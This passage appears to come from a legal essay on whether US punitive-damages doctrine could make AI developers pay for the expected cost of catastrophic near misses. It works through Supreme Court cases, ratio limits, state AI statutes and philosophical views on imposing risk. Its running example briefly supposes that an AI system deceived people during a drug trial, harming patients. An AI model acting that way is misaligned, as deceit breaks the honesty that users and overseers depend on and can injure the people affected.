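Even if a court could measure *N*, the uncollectable expected harm, exactly, it might lack the power to charge for it. The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process. The Supreme Court reads this as giving states broad discretion over punitive damages but barring "grossly excessive" ones (Congressional Research Service 2007). In the case of the repainted cars, *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected a $2 million award to a buyer who had lost $4,000. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

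### A ceiling on the multiplier

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Curtis Campbell, a Utah driver, had caused a fatal crash, and his insurer refused to settle the claims for the $50,000 his policy covered. The company assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, but after losing at trial it suggested they put their house up for sale. They sued, and the Utah courts eventually awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive.

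A ratio of nine to one makes the total ten times the harm, which is enough for the economists' multiplier if the injurer had at least a 10% chance of being held liable. The firm that pays for one toxic leak in four would owe $18 million in punitive damages on top of $6 million in compensation, a ratio of three to one. A firm that pays for one leak in a hundred would owe punitive damages of 99 times compensation. The Court added that when compensation is substantial, an equal sum in punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows, and it treated the Campbells' $1 million as substantial. A one-to-one ratio is enough only for injurers who are held liable at least half the time.

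In *BMW* the Court accepted that a higher ratio may be justified where "the injury is hard to detect", and it repeated the point in *State Farm*. But in *State Farm* Utah's highest court had relied partly on testimony that the insurer's secretive practices would lead to punishment in at most one case in 50,000, and the justices replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Taken at face value, the figure would have justified a total award of $50 billion. The case was a poor test of the theory, because most of the practices in evidence had nothing to do with claims like the Campbells'. Legal economists filed briefs on both sides, with Polinsky and others urging the Court to reverse the award and Hylton urging it to affirm.

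### The plaintiff's own share of the catastrophe

Punitive awards for near misses depend on courts considering potential harm, as the Supreme Court did in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An energy company had attacked another firm's title to mineral rights as part of a scheme to reduce the royalties it paid. The jury awarded the victims $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of more than 500 to one. Justice Stevens compared the $10 million with what the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked, which was perhaps $5 million to $8.3 million. Even a potential loss of $1 million would make the ratio ten to one.

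Only two other justices joined that reasoning. Justice Kennedy also voted to uphold the award, but according to a commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal articles, he rejected the potential-harm argument and relied on how reprehensible the conduct was. Later majorities nevertheless adopted the comparison with potential harm, so courts can use it today.

The developer in the drug trial differs from TXO because it did not plan a catastrophe. In *BMW*, the Court described the relevant harm as harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction hardly fits that description. TXO's scheme also threatened the people who sued, whereas a catastrophe would fall on nearly everyone.

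In the running example, 200 patients each suffer $500,000 of harm, and *N* is $80 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death is a $10 harm to each patient. The 200 patients together account for $2,000 of the $80 billion, or one part in 40 million, and the rest is potential harm to other people.

Stevens did not discount the victims' loss by the chance that TXO's scheme would succeed. A court that followed him could count each patient's potential harm as a whole life, though that would be generous, since TXO was trying to cause the loss in its case. The table applies the Court's ratios to each way of counting and compares the results with the $800 billion needed when a near miss has a 10% chance of reaching court.

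| What counts as harm to each patient | Harm counted | Ratio | Punitive damages per patient | Total for 200 patients | Share of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injury alone | $500,000 | 1 to 1 | $500,000 | $100 million | 0.01% |
| The injury and a one-in-a-million chance of death | $500,010 | 9 to 1 | $4.5 million | $900 million | 0.1% |
| The injury and the full value of a life | $10.5 million | 9 to 1 | $94.5 million | $18.9 billion | 2.4% |

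Even in the last row, the developer would expect to pay only $1.9 billion for $80 billion of expected harm.

If everyone at risk could sue, all $80 billion would count as potential harm to plaintiffs. But American courts generally require an injury before they award damages for carelessness. Some let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical check-ups, but a risk of extinction that has passed creates no need for check-ups.

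### Strangers to the lawsuit

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred punitive damages for most of the remaining $80 billion. Jesse Williams had died of lung cancer after years of smoking Marlboros, and his widow argued that the manufacturer had deceived him about the danger. Her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over 40 years. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring "strangers to the litigation". It also specified that the potential harm in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

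This is a problem for the economists' multiplier too. A lawyer who asked a jury to charge the leaking firm for leaks that injured other people would invite the error in the Williams case. The lawyer could argue instead that the firm had a three-in-four chance of getting away with this leak, and that the award has to be large enough to make such a leak unprofitable. The arithmetic is the same, but every number now concerns the plaintiff's own injury. The Court did not consider this version of the argument, and its answer in *State Farm* is not encouraging, but a lawyer can still make it. Nobody can restate *N* in this way, because nearly all of it is harm to other people.

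Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons for the rule. First, a defendant cannot answer the claims of absent victims, for instance by showing that another smoker knew cigarettes were dangerous. Second, a jury would have to guess how many such victims there were and how badly they were hurt. The first reason is a weaker objection to a near-miss award, because a developer can bring its own experts to dispute the risk, and few of the people in danger did anything that would weaken their individual claims. The second is a much stronger one, because extinction risk has to be estimated without any past cases, whereas Oregon's smokers could in principle be counted.

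In *BMW* the Court allowed Alabama to protect its own consumers but not those of the whole country. So even if a state could award punitive damages for danger to people outside the lawsuit, it might have to count only the danger to its own residents. California has about 40 million people, whose share of the $80 billion is $400 million.

#### Danger as evidence of blame

The jury may still hear about the wider danger. Breyer accepted that risking harm to many people is likely to be more reprehensible than risking harm to a few. He also accepted that a lawyer may argue that the defendant posed a grave risk to the public even if nobody else was hurt. The patients' experts could therefore testify that the system might have killed everyone. The jury could treat that risk as a reason to punish the developer severely for what it did to the patients, but could not add a separate sum for the danger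 to everyone else.

The dissenters doubted that anyone could apply this distinction. Justice Stevens wrote that a jury which increases an award because others were hurt is punishing the defendant for their injuries, however the judge describes it. He saw punitive damages as a sanction for public harm that a defendant has "caused or threatened", which would cover a near miss. Justice Ginsburg could not see how a jury was supposed to use the evidence of harm to others.

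The distinction discourages precision. A judge who told jurors to calculate *N* and divide it among the plaintiffs would be asking them to make the developer pay for danger to strangers. If jurors instead weighed that danger only in judging the developer's blame, and didn't explain their award, it would be easier to defend on appeal but harder for a developer to predict. It would also have to stay within the ratios.

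### The requirement of malice or recklessness

A plaintiff has to show that punitive damages are available before the amount becomes an issue. American states generally require malice, fraud or recklessness, and many require stronger proof of this than of the rest of the claim.

Neither economic argument depends on the defendant's state of mind. A firm that pays for one leak in four has too little reason to prevent leaks even if it never meant to hide one. A developer that believes its system is safe pays no more for the risk of extinction than a cynical one does. If courts charged only reckless developers for uncollectable harm, the others might still deploy systems whose risks outweighed their benefits.

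Some near misses would meet the requirement. On a common definition, a person is reckless if they know of a danger and fail to take a precaution that costs little compared with the risk. A developer that knew of $80 billion in expected harm and refused to spend $10 million to halve it would clearly be reckless. A developer that declined to spend $30 billion for the same reduction might be negligent, since the precaution would have prevented $40 billion in expected harm, but it would be hard to call that cost small compared with the risk. A developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution would be neither reckless nor negligent, although the remaining expected harm might still be large.

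Weil wants to remove the requirement for these awards and expects legislatures to do it. Some courts could not, because the requirement is in a statute. California's civil code, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Where judges made the rule, they could change it, but they would be altering a long-established principle to impose an enormous payment on a defendant that had no warning. Fair notice is one of the Supreme Court's main concerns about punitive damages.

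A statute would give notice but would not remove every constitutional objection. In *State Farm* the Court held that punitive damages are proper only when conduct is so reprehensible that compensation is not enough. It listed five signs of this: physical rather than economic harm, disregard for others' safety, a financially vulnerable victim, repeated misconduct, and malice or deceit rather than accident. The drug trial caused physical harm, but the deceit was the system's and the developer did not intend it. If the developer had also been careful, physical harm might be the only clear sign, and the Court warned that one sign may not be enough.

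#### Recent legislation

Recent state laws on frontier AI rely on public penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's attorney general also enforces that state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025. Neither law lets an injured person collect punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen. The strict liability in the Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil helped write would not, by itself, allow this either.

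Such penalties could count against a near-miss award, since courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm* the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine, and the award was 14,500 times that amount. An $800 billion award would be 800,000 times California's $1 million penalty. A legislature that wanted courts to award damages for catastrophic risk could help by setting a public penalty of similar size, though it would then have less need for the private lawsuit.

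The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, started a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Its existing summary of tort law reserves punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because of an evil motive or reckless indifference to the rights of others. The new project is to produce principles that advise courts and legislatures but do not bind them. If the principles recommended awards for unrealised risk, a state would have to adopt the recommendation, and *Philip Morris* would still apply.

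### Whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

The Court's distinction has some moral appeal. The undetected leaks injured real people, and it seems fair that the firm should answer for them when a court catches it. The catastrophe has not happened, so a developer that pays for it is answering for exposing people to a risk rather than for injuring them.

The contrast is less sharp for a firm that does not cause harm repeatedly. When a company has 40 leaks a year, the multiplier charges it for leaks it caused. A firm that is caught after the only leak in its history still pays $24 million, including $18 million for three other leaks that never happened. Deterrence can justify the extra $18 million, because the firm faced the right expected payment when it decided how careful to be, but the same argument can justify a near-miss award.

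Both awards then resemble the lottery that the philosopher David Lewis described in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Lewis considered why the law punishes successful attempts at murder more severely than failed ones, when luck may be the only difference. He compared this to a lottery in which every attempted murderer runs the same risk of the heavier sentence, and he was unsure whether such a lottery was just. If ten developers each take the same $80 billion risk with a 10% chance of a near miss, on average one pays $800 billion and the other nine pay nothing. All ten had the same chance of paying, but the one that pays did nothing worse than the others. A fee before deployment would charge all ten the same amount.

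Exposure to a risk may also be a harm in its own right, a view Claire Finkelstein defends in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). People have reason to want a lower chance of injury, and will pay for one, so someone who raises that chance leaves them worse off even if nothing happens. On this view, the developer slightly harmed each of eight billion people, and the $80 billion is the sum of those harms.

*Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (Perry 1995) denies that risk alone is harm. One difficulty with counting it as harm is that a probability often describes how little somebody knows. Suppose investigators find after the drug trial that the system could never have made a pathogen. Then nobody was ever in danger from one, and everybody's life has gone as it would have otherwise. But *N* is still $80 billion if that was the reasonable estimate when the developer deployed the system. An award based on that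 estimate is hard to explain as payment for a harm. It makes more sense as a response to a decision that was wrong on the evidence the developer had.

Imposing a risk could be wrong without being harmful. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), connects the wrong with autonomy. Someone who sets traps in a field takes away safe paths across it, even from a walker who happens to miss every trap. The comparison fits a dangerous AI system imperfectly, since a one-in-a-million risk would not change anybody's plans. But no one can avoid a risk of extinction the way a walker can avoid the field.

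This account needs a limit. If every risk, however small, wronged the people exposed to it, driving to work would wrong every pedestrian on the way. George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers one. Drivers expose one another to roughly equal dangers, but someone who imposes a much greater danger on others than they impose in return owes them compensation if it injures them. AI developers impose a risk on the public that the public does not impose on them. But Fletcher's principle applies only to people who are injured, and extending it to people who escaped unhurt takes a further argument.

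The view that imposing a risk is itself a wrong seems the strongest of these, at least when the developer had no good justification for the risk. It supports some penalty, but it does not show that the penalty should equal *N/q*, an amount that comes from the economics of deterrence. It also does not explain why 200 patients should collect for a wrong done equally to eight billion people. A penalty owed to the public would fit this view better than damages owed to a plaintiff.

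### Who should receive the money

Sharkey, who criticizes the Court's retributive approach, has proposed treating part of a punitive award as "societal damages", which would compensate other people injured by the same conduct. In the leaking firm's case, the victims in court would keep their $6 million. The other $18 million would go into a fund for neighbours who later discovered that a leak had hurt them, since their injuries justified the larger award.

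Calling the money compensation may not be enough for the plan to overcome the objection about strangers. Stevens would have allowed juries to punish for harm to others, but he thought that awarding compensatory damages for such harm might be unconstitutional when nobody had offered evidence of what those people had lost. A fund could meet this concern by letting the firm contest each claim and returning any unspent money to the firm. But the firm would then expect to pay less than the full harm whenever victims failed to come forward, which is the problem the multiplier was meant to solve.

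When a catastrophe did not happen, there are no other injured people to find. The nearest equivalent is everyone who was at risk, which fits Hanson's preference for a diffuse recipient. Dividing $800 billion among eight billion people gives each of them $100. Each bore a risk worth $10 and had a 10% chance of receiving the $100, so on average the payment matches the risk. Sending $100 to everyone on Earth would be impractical, though, and a safety fund or a national treasury would be a crude substitute, because most of the people who bore the risk do not live in the country that would collect the money.

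States already take a share of some punitive awards. Oregon was entitled to part of the $79.5 million in *Philip Morris*, and Stevens thought this made the award more like a criminal fine. A state share could help justify an award for danger to the public, but it could also subject the award to another constitutional limit, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Court held in 1989 that the ban does not cover punitive damages that go entirely to a private plaintiff. That exemption becomes weaker as the government keeps more of a near-miss award.

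The patients would still need a reason to pursue such a difficult case, but far less than $4 billion each would be enough. One ten-thousandth of the $800 billion would give each patient $400,000 on top of compensation.
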